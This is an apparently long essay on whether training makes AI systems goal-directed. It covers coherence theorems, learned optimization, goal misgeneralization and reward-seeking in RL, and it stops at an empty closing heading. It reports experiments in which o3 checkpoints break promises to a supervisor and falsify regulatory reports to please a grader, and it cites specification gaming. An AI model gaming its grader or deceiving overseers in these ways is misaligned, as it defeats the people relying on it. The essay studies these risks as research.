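In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a player's choices between gambles meet a few conditions, an observer can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the player always picks the gamble with the highest average utility. Economists adopted this as their standard model of how people make risky decisions.

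AI researchers later adopted the model. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has long been the field's standard textbook. It defines AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act on it. A rational agent picks the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. The designer sets this measure, so an agent can be rational without having a goal of its own. One of the book's examples is a vacuum cleaner that sucks if the floor under it is dirty and otherwise moves to the next square. It counts as rational in a world of two squares, though it consists of a few fixed rules.

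Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, takes the model to its limit by defining an ideal agent mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but Hutter could prove theorems about it. He made the pursuit of reward part of AIXI's definition rather than deriving it from intelligence.

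Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) applied rational choice theory to the risks of advanced AI. He argued that AI systems would turn their goals into utility functions, protect those functions from change, and adopt intermediate goals such as acquiring resources. But he started by defining an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

The model appealed to people because once a researcher had written down a utility function and some probabilities, they could prove claims about what a much smarter system would do. In 2008 nobody had comparable mathematics for a text predictor whose behaviour depends on its prompt. People who wanted to reason carefully about machines that did not exist yet could do it well only for machines with goals. This probably influenced which machines they imagined, though it is hard to say how much.

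Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated this suspicion in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asks why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics, and answers that there are excellent reasons to use this one besides habit and convenience.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms.

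| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when both come with a 50% chance of Z, and likewise for other probabilities |
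| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ.

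The agent's utilities come from its own choices. Suppose it prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing, and that the car has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 30% chance of the car, the bicycle's utility is 0.3. The agent must then prefer a 50% chance of the bicycle, with an expected utility of 0.15, to a 10% chance of the car, with an expected utility of 0.1.

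These numbers summarize the agent's choices. The agent doesn't have to store or calculate them, and they could take any values. An agent that prefers getting nothing to getting the bicycle, and the bicycle to the car, satisfies the axioms equally well. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any real system satisfies the axioms.

### The money pump and the argument from sure losses

To argue that capable systems will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, writers add the claim that systems that violate them can end up worse off through their own choices. The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

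Gustafsson starts with a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (contract C). Suppose there is also an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B). The professor might prefer A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to them than $500, and still prefer C to A, because $1,000 matters more than two steps.

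If each swap costs a dollar, the professor pays three dollars to exchange A for C, C for B, and then B for A, and ends up with the contract they started with. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in some way the professor cares about and worse in none. Here, that other strategy was to refuse every swap.

The argument about AI generalises from this case. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that an observer will be able to describe sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety use the term "coherence theorems" for results that would support the first premise.

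Yudkowsky's main example is a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To avoid missing any such improvement, the administrator has to spend as though every life had the same price. For instance, they might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse everything that costs more. Their spending will be consistent with some price even if they hate the idea of pricing lives and never think of a number.

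Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he argues that a machine much smarter than people would still look coherent to them because they would not notice its remaining mistakes. He also says that coherence does not settle what to value. The administrator in the example already has a goal. The example shows how to pursue that goal without waste, but it does not show whether a capable system needs a goal.

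### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this objection precise in 2018. He pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right at random, and in three steps it happens to twitch left, right and right. We can define a utility function that gives one point for each step on which the robot's twitch matches this sequence. The robot scores three, and each of the seven other possible sequences scores two or less. The robot has therefore maximised this function, though it has no interest in resources or survival. We can define such a function for any system and any number of steps, so we cannot infer anything about what a system will do from knowing only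 that it maximises some utility function.

Behaviour that looks like a money pump can also be explained by preferences about more than the final outcome. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money. As Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back.

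The same reasoning applies to an apparent loss in Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. A commenter pointed out that every trade is an improvement if Alice dislikes fruit, with an apple worth −2 and an orange −7. Her holdings are then worth −23 at the start and −21, −18 and −17 after the successive trades.

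The theorem makes stronger predictions if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time, such as who owns what. An agent with such a utility function cannot value a round trip back to the same state for its own sake. But the axioms don't require an AI's preferences to take this form, so anyone who adds the restriction needs a separate reason for it.

Shah gives another argument that the theorem alone cannot show that a capable AI would be dangerous. In a world without chance, where the AI predicts everything perfectly, it would presumably be just as dangerous. Yet most of the axioms concern probabilities and would no longer matter there, which leaves little besides transitivity. It would be very surprising if ranking its options consistently were enough to make an AI dangerous.

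Some defenders of the original argument reply that training would remove such odd preferences. RL that scores later outcomes penalises a system for spending resources only to end up where it started, even if an observer could invent a utility function that justifies the behaviour. This is a good reply, but it uses a fact about training to supply the premise that Shah said was missing. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to deriving this from the theorem.

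In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity might provide that connection. The twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch, so after a thousand steps it is as long as the record of the robot's behaviour. "Win at chess" is three words long and helps to predict a program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. Learning that a system maximises a simple function of outcomes is therefore informative, but it requires studying the system or how its developers trained it.

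### Preferences with gaps

Shah accepts that capable systems will maximise some utility function but denies that this is informative. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no one has shown even that much. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews the results that writers on AI safety cite and finds none that proves the first step of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern sure losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, concerns dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

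Thornley thinks writers have overlooked the completeness axiom. An agent can violate it even if it always chooses something when it has to, because lacking a preference is not always indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can describe their preferences. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) explains that such gaps can arise without confusion, when someone finds several conflicting ways of weighing the options reasonable.

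A money pump can also exploit gaps in a person's preferences. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar.

Thornley answers that the person can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar for the album, they refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing does not go against their preferences, because they did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that an agent that knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not work against such an agent either.

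Thornley's title is partly a dispute about terminology. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and there are many such results. But the argument does have a gap, and that gap might be useful. Thornley has proposed building agents with a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to prevent its own shutdown.

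In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that gaps like these tend not to last. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

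Suppose John and David start with mushroom pizza on 50 evenings and anchovy on another 50. On 10 of the mushroom evenings somebody offers to swap the pizza for anchovy, and John vetoes it. On 20 of the anchovy evenings somebody offers to swap it for pepperoni, and David vetoes it. Both could do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on anchovy, and David gives up his on pepperoni if a coin lands heads. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy, and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and so to become a utility maximiser.

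Thornley replied that the contract helps only because John and David judge each swap without looking ahead. If an agent knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both trades without a contract and keep its preferential gap. If it doesn't know, it won't notice what it has missed and has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded that their traders look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They consider this realistic if something else, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences in advance.

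On that defence, an agent that can plan ahead has little reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences, but training might fill them in, as Thornley accepts. Developers who want a gap, such as one about shutdown, may therefore have to train for it and check that later training has not removed it.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The second step of the argument is that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Adam Bales, a co-author of the 2024 review of catastrophe arguments, doubts this too, although it seems more plausible than the first step. He points out that some very successful institutions have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards vote this way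 and their companies do well, presumably because nobody is in a position to keep charging them to switch from one plan to the next.

Bales argues more generally that avoiding money pumps is worth less than it seems. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI can also lie to it, threaten it or use information it lacks, and even perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it.

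Making a system consistent also takes a lot of effort. An agent that describes its situation by 50 yes-or-no facts has to allow for more than a quadrillion possible states. Developers could instead put that effort into making the system better at, for example, finance, which might protect it more than consistency would. And an AI with circular preferences that builds a successor might not want to remove the circularity, because the successor would then pay for some things that the original considers worse.

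Some of this may apply less to AI models than to boards. Anyone with access to a model can question it thousands of times to map its preferences, and every copy will have much the same ones. A flaw that would be harmless in one company could be profitable to exploit in a shopping agent with millions of users. This fits the weaker claim Bales is willing to accept, that developers and competition will push AI towards consistency, mostly in situations that are common or carry a serious risk of exploitation.

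### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, defends a similar claim in more detail. Grace agrees with Shah that coherence does not logically imply goals, but thinks the more important question is which behaviour coherence makes more likely. An incoherent system may have a reason to reform itself, its makers may have a reason to fix it, and it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

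Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that is worse than the $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function under which these choices are optimal, as Shah did for the twitching robot. But if the assistant actually values gyms and money and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, and its user will notice the problem even if it doesn't.

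Grace expects an assistant that becomes more coherent to keep roughly the same values. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones will more likely settle on 12 than come to prefer some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so be more effective at pursuing whatever it already wanted. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards goal-directedness.

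This answers Shah only for systems that have something like preferences inside them, separate from their behaviour. Grace admits that what this means isn't obvious, and that the argument may not apply directly to a system without such preferences. Researchers can measure how consistent a language model's choices are, but they can't tell from consistency alone what produces those choices.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is either. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and cites a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million taken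 away from each. These choices therefore violate independence, but people who make them still run companies and win wars.

That example also shows why the objections to the theorems are only partly reassuring. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically makes some outcomes more likely than others, which includes people with inconsistent preferences. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning does not require a utility function either. Someone who cannot choose between the egg and the album would still rather have both, and might steal both. A preferential gap therefore makes an agent safer only if it lies between the options that matter for safety.

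However, a system can have goals without pursuing them relentlessly. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which have some goals but are probably more useful than they would be if they single-mindedly maximised something. If customers want AI that behaves similarly, developers have a reason to resist the pressure that Grace describes.

Her argument is the most defensible version of the case from rational choice, and it applies to systems that already care about outcomes. It gives some reason to expect a weakly goal-directed system to become more so, especially if developers keep training it to waste less, but almost no reason to expect a system that starts without goals to develop them. Any case for expecting goals in such a system has to rest on what training does to a model.

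## How training could give a model goals

Developers train a modern language model with a procedure that adjusts billions of parameters to raise the model's score. They don't set the parameters or write in a goal themselves, but many researchers expect training to produce goals anyway. On a wide range of tasks, a model can score well by working out where each possible action would lead and taking the one with the best result. A model that does this is pursuing an outcome, even if nobody chose that outcome for it.

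### Training as a search over programs

Rohin Shah rejects the argument from coherence but has put forward a version of this one. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by DeepMind researchers, contains the first public write-up of his version. Shah replaces the many tricks of real training with a very simple method. It starts with a network whose parameters are random, makes a small random change to them, and keeps the change only if the network then does better at the training task. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Real training calculates which changes will help, so it needs far fewer steps. Shah thinks the two methods raise the same safety problems, because both search for a program that scores well.

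He assumes that the search is large, that feedback is frequent, and that the network is flexible enough to represent a huge variety of programs. The task must also be so hard that only a very capable program does well at it. Under those conditions, he expects the search to find a program that approximates four steps:

1. Generate all possible plans.
2. Use a model of the world to predict the consequences of each plan.
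3. Score those consequences on some metric, *M*.
4. Execute the plan with the highest score.

No computer could follow these steps literally on a long task. With 20 possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are more than 10³⁹ plans. Shah therefore expects a trained model to approximate the results with far less computation. For him, a key uncertainty is what that approximation would look like and whether it would be dangerous in the same way.

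The metric *M* is part of the model and can differ from the training score, which is outside it. Suppose a company trains a model to run a help desk and scores it by customers' ratings. The model's *M* might be the ratings, the number of problems it solves, or how pleased the customers sound. If these rise and fall together during training, models pursuing any of them will get similar scores, and the search will not distinguish between them.

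The survey lists as one weakness of Shah's argument that he says too little about why the program would reason about consequences at all. A program could also score well by following many fixed rules.

### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives some reasons why training could produce a model with goals. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for one that rates highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in well because somebody optimized its shape, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, or it could carry out its own search. They call the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective, to distinguish them from the training process and the score that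 training uses.

Their main reason to expect learned search is that it is compact and works in new situations. Suppose a company trains a robot to fetch goods in ten warehouses, each with 200 shelves. A robot that memorises a route from every shelf to every other shelf has to store nearly 400,000 routes, and none of them helps in an eleventh warehouse. A general method for finding routes takes up much less room and works in all eleven. So the more varied the training environments are, the more strongly training should favour search. But searching takes time whenever the model runs, so a developer makes learned search less likely by rewarding quick answers or by training on a narrow task where memorised responses are enough.

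Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that training can produce look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They studied its neural network without the search software that normally runs with it. In positions with a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they disrupted that activity, the network chose worse moves. But chess has clear rules and a fixed aim, which make it easy for planning to develop.

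### Heuristics and goals

Richard Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) distinguishes the two possible outcomes of training by what happens inside the network. A network follows heuristics if it goes straight from recognising a situation to choosing an action. It pursues goals if it represents outcomes its actions might lead to, evaluates them, and picks actions that lead to the ones it rates highly. Ngo defines a goal as an outcome that the network consistently evaluates as good by its own learned standard, which may differ from the training score.

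A coding model that follows heuristics might add an import statement whenever it sees a missing-import error. A model that pursues the goal of working code would do the same, but if the import were unavailable, it would look for a different library or write the function itself. The two models are hard to tell apart on familiar problems, and Ngo makes it harder by allowing the representation of outcomes, the evaluation and the search to be implicit.

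A large bundle of heuristics may also be enough for most of the work people want done. Some heuristics are general, such as "When stuck, check what changed since it last worked", which helps with software, plumbing and accounting. A network with billions of parameters has room for many such heuristics. Success on an unfamiliar task is therefore only weak evidence that a model represents the outcome it brings about.

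Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models in a vocabulary that avoids this choice. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the model that influences its actions, and particular contexts can activate it. The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats motivations as one kind of pattern. A motivation favours actions that the model predicts will lead to a certain result. On this view, a model can have dozens of motivations, each active only in some contexts, without any coherent long-term goal. This seems to describe current models better than either a pure planner or a pure rule-follower does, but few predictions follow from it without an account of which patterns training will strengthen.

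### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks models that can solve long tasks will have goals. In a 2023 essay he argued that this ability goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it keeps steering towards it when obstacles come up, whether or not it feels anything.

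Suppose an agent has to open a restaurant, but its supplier goes bankrupt, the city refuses a permit, and the head chef quits a week before opening night. Nobody could have listed all these problems beforehand and written a rule for each. To succeed, the agent has to recognise each one as an obstacle to opening the restaurant and find a way around it.

Soares adds that a system trained to achieve a target needn't want that target. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for things such as food, warmth and company. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from MIRI that Soares co-wrote, concludes that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in goal-oriented ways and very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

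"Wanting" has no agreed test. If it means only that a system gets through long tasks despite obstacles, Soares's claim is close to true by definition. If it also means that the system would resist when its user cancels the task, then finishing long tasks does not show that the system wants anything. An agent might spend six hours working around a broken library and stop as soon as its user tells it to. That agent wants something only in the first sense, but resistance is what makes a misaligned system hard to correct.

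Soares has also argued that effectiveness has a logical structure of its own, so training that makes a system much more capable will tend to find it. The DeepMind survey credits Ngo with the reply that this structure might support accurate thinking before it supports the pursuit of goals, in which case people would get a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent. Companies now train models heavily on long tasks, so they may train models to pursue goals before anyone learns whether the tool would have come first.

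### A mouse that preferred the corner

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse often ignored it and went efficiently to the empty corner.

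The network still found its way through mazes it had never seen, so it had kept its skill at navigating but used it to reach the wrong place. Training could not have corrected the mistake, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward in every training maze.

However, the behaviour alone does not show that the network represented the corner as a goal, because a strong tendency to move up and to the right would look much the same. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) therefore looked inside a related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could partly steer the mouse towards other squares by altering activity in those channels. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context and represented them in a redundant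 and scattered way. That is closer to Betley's picture of many patterns than to Shah's four steps with a single *M*.

Small experiments like this one show that misgeneralization is possible and that good performance in training can hide it. They provide little evidence of how often it will happen in large models, because the researchers deliberately set up the coincidence between cheese and corner. The maze network also could not recognize that it was in training or plan for anything beyond the maze. Misgeneralization was easy to reduce in a similar game, where a character learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin that was always placed there. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in a small share of training levels.

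### Reward as a signal and as an aim

As in the cheese example, a model can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with success during training. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it does not follow that RL produces models that want reward, even though reward coincides with success in every environment. Reward is a number that the training software uses to determine how to change the network's parameters, and the network need not observe that number, let alone care about it.

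In Turner's example, a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish. Training then strengthens whatever computation made it grab the rubbish, perhaps one that triggers a grabbing motion when rubbish appears near the centre of its view. After enough training, the robot reliably picks up rubbish, but training has not strengthened any thought about reward, because the robot never had one. In the extreme case, a network could store a table of good actions for each training environment and score perfectly without having any goals.

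Turner argues that rewarding a system does not automatically make it think about reward. This does not settle what happens when a system already thinks about reward. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about RL, graders and test suites before its own RL begins. If it sometimes reasons about how its work will be graded, and those attempts score better, RL will strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthened the grabbing motion.

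### Why a trait spreads during RL

The speed at which this happens can be put in an equation. In one common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), borrowing from population genetics, gives the effect on a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts:

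Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the amount that one batch of training adds to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight. Ā is the behaviour's average advantage, the average number of standard deviations by which attempts with the behaviour score above the group average. The constant κη depends on the training recipe.

Suppose that attempts in which a model reasons about its grader succeed 60% of the time, and other attempts 40%. If 10% of attempts contain this reasoning, the overall success rate is 42%, the standard deviation is about 0.49, and Ā is (0.60 − 0.42)/0.49, or about 0.36. The product π · Ā is then about 0.036. If only 1% of attempts contain the reasoning, the product is about 0.004, so the reasoning spreads at a ninth of the speed. The product peaks at 0.1 when half of attempts contain the reasoning, then falls as the reasoning becomes universal, because a behaviour that appears in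 every attempt can't do better than average. If no attempt contains the reasoning, it never spreads, as with Turner's robot.

The habits a model has before RL therefore matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this tendency for common strategies to get further ahead "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the frequency of alignment-relevant behaviours before RL helped predict their frequency afterwards, but that RL could change it dramatically. Also considering the advantage each behaviour had under the reward improved the predictions.

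*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for these pressures called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about why a trait becomes more common with quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

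To see why variety could have this effect, suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model gets 100,000 chances to learn the tricks that work there. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 environments, the model gets only 100 chances to learn each environment's tricks, but it can still practise "work out what the grader checks, and provide that" in all 100,000 attempts.

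*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a separate toy model, works this out in more detail. In the toy model, each attempt by the AI either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and the AI gets better at whichever approach it practises. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, but reasoning about reward can become dominant because an early lead gives it more of the practice. Adding environments favours reasoning about reward if it starts with an advantage in skill and its lessons carry over between environments at least as well as local tricks do. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to become dominant.

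These are large assumptions. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help when the model also reasons about reward, which the essay itself calls unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general strategies of every kind, including reading the instructions carefully. OpenAI reports that RL on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved models on dozens of benchmarks, including areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Researchers therefore have to measure whether reward-seeking spreads in a real training run.

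### Testing o3 for reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that tries to please its grader usually behaves like one that tries to please its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes its grader wants. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

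They began with matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. For each test, they generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and style guides, that described two parties with opposite preferences. In one set, OpenAI's grader favoured double quotation marks and users favoured single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. The documents described only what the parties preferred, never how an AI behaved, so the model could not appear to be a reward-seeker just by imitating an AI described in them.

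Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The experiment also needed two opposing parties. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted that style.

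If *R*₁ is how often a copy uses a style when the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ is how often the other copy uses it when the other party does, the measure is

Δ = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The measure uses log odds so that it stays meaningful for styles that a model almost always or almost never uses. The researchers compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law) on three features of style. Testing all six pairs of parties in both directions on each feature took 36 trained copies of every version of o3.

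To check the method, they first trained three copies of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which model was which. It partly failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

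In o3, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the earliest version to the latest, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model's choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed little, so RL had not made it more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other sets that the researchers examined closely.

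The second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its assignment only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
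|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. That belief therefore left its behavior largely unchanged, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

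Højmark and colleagues also compared two open-weight models with copies that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results are the best evidence so far that ordinary RL can strengthen something like an aim that nobody intended. A fixed habit, such as using double quotation marks, would not change when a model reads that its grader prefers single ones. But the results come from one run of one model, and mostly from coding. The versions tested had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. The method also depends on the model recalling the documents, which it often failed to do in some environments, and differences between the sets of documents might have favoured one party for unrelated reasons.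 The researchers checked whether the rise came from later versions absorbing documents better or thinking for longer, and found that neither explained it.

Some evidence from inside a model also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, which is the condition for a trait to spread under the equation.

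Reward-seeking would also be harder to remove than the mouse's preference for the corner. Once the cheese is moved, the mouse loses reward if it still heads for the corner. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards keeps earning reward when developers vary the tasks. If van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is right, variety might even strengthen reward-seeking.

### Short training tasks and longer aims

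None of this shows that the aims last beyond a task. RL takes place in episodes, each a single attempt that ends with a score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on the current episode. If an episode lasts two hours, such a model has no reason to care what happens afterward, and little use for a plan to gain power over years.

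Training on bounded tasks may therefore produce only bounded aims. A model that cared about the distant future would get no extra reward for it, and would lose reward whenever it sacrificed the present task. But it would lose no reward if it did the task well as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another objective.

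Ngo expects developers to train on longer tasks, which would weaken the case for bounded aims. But task length has a practical limit, because a year-long training episode yields only one score a year and RL needs a great many. Developers who want an agent to run a business for a year will probably have to train it mostly on tasks that take hours or days, and rely on what it learns carrying over to the longer job. The maze network went to the wrong place after a much smaller change between training and use.

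## How goal-directed current models are

In 2023 there was little sign that AI models pursued goals their developers had not set. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) drew on published research and interviews with six AI researchers who worked on the subject. It found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose. For example, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle and hit targets, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race.

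But Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. One interviewee described the evidence for goal-directedness as weaker too, and suspected that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, the lack of examples was weak evidence about what later models would do.

Researchers have since worked out several ways to measure goal-directedness, and AI companies have released accounts of agents doing things that nobody intended.

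### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

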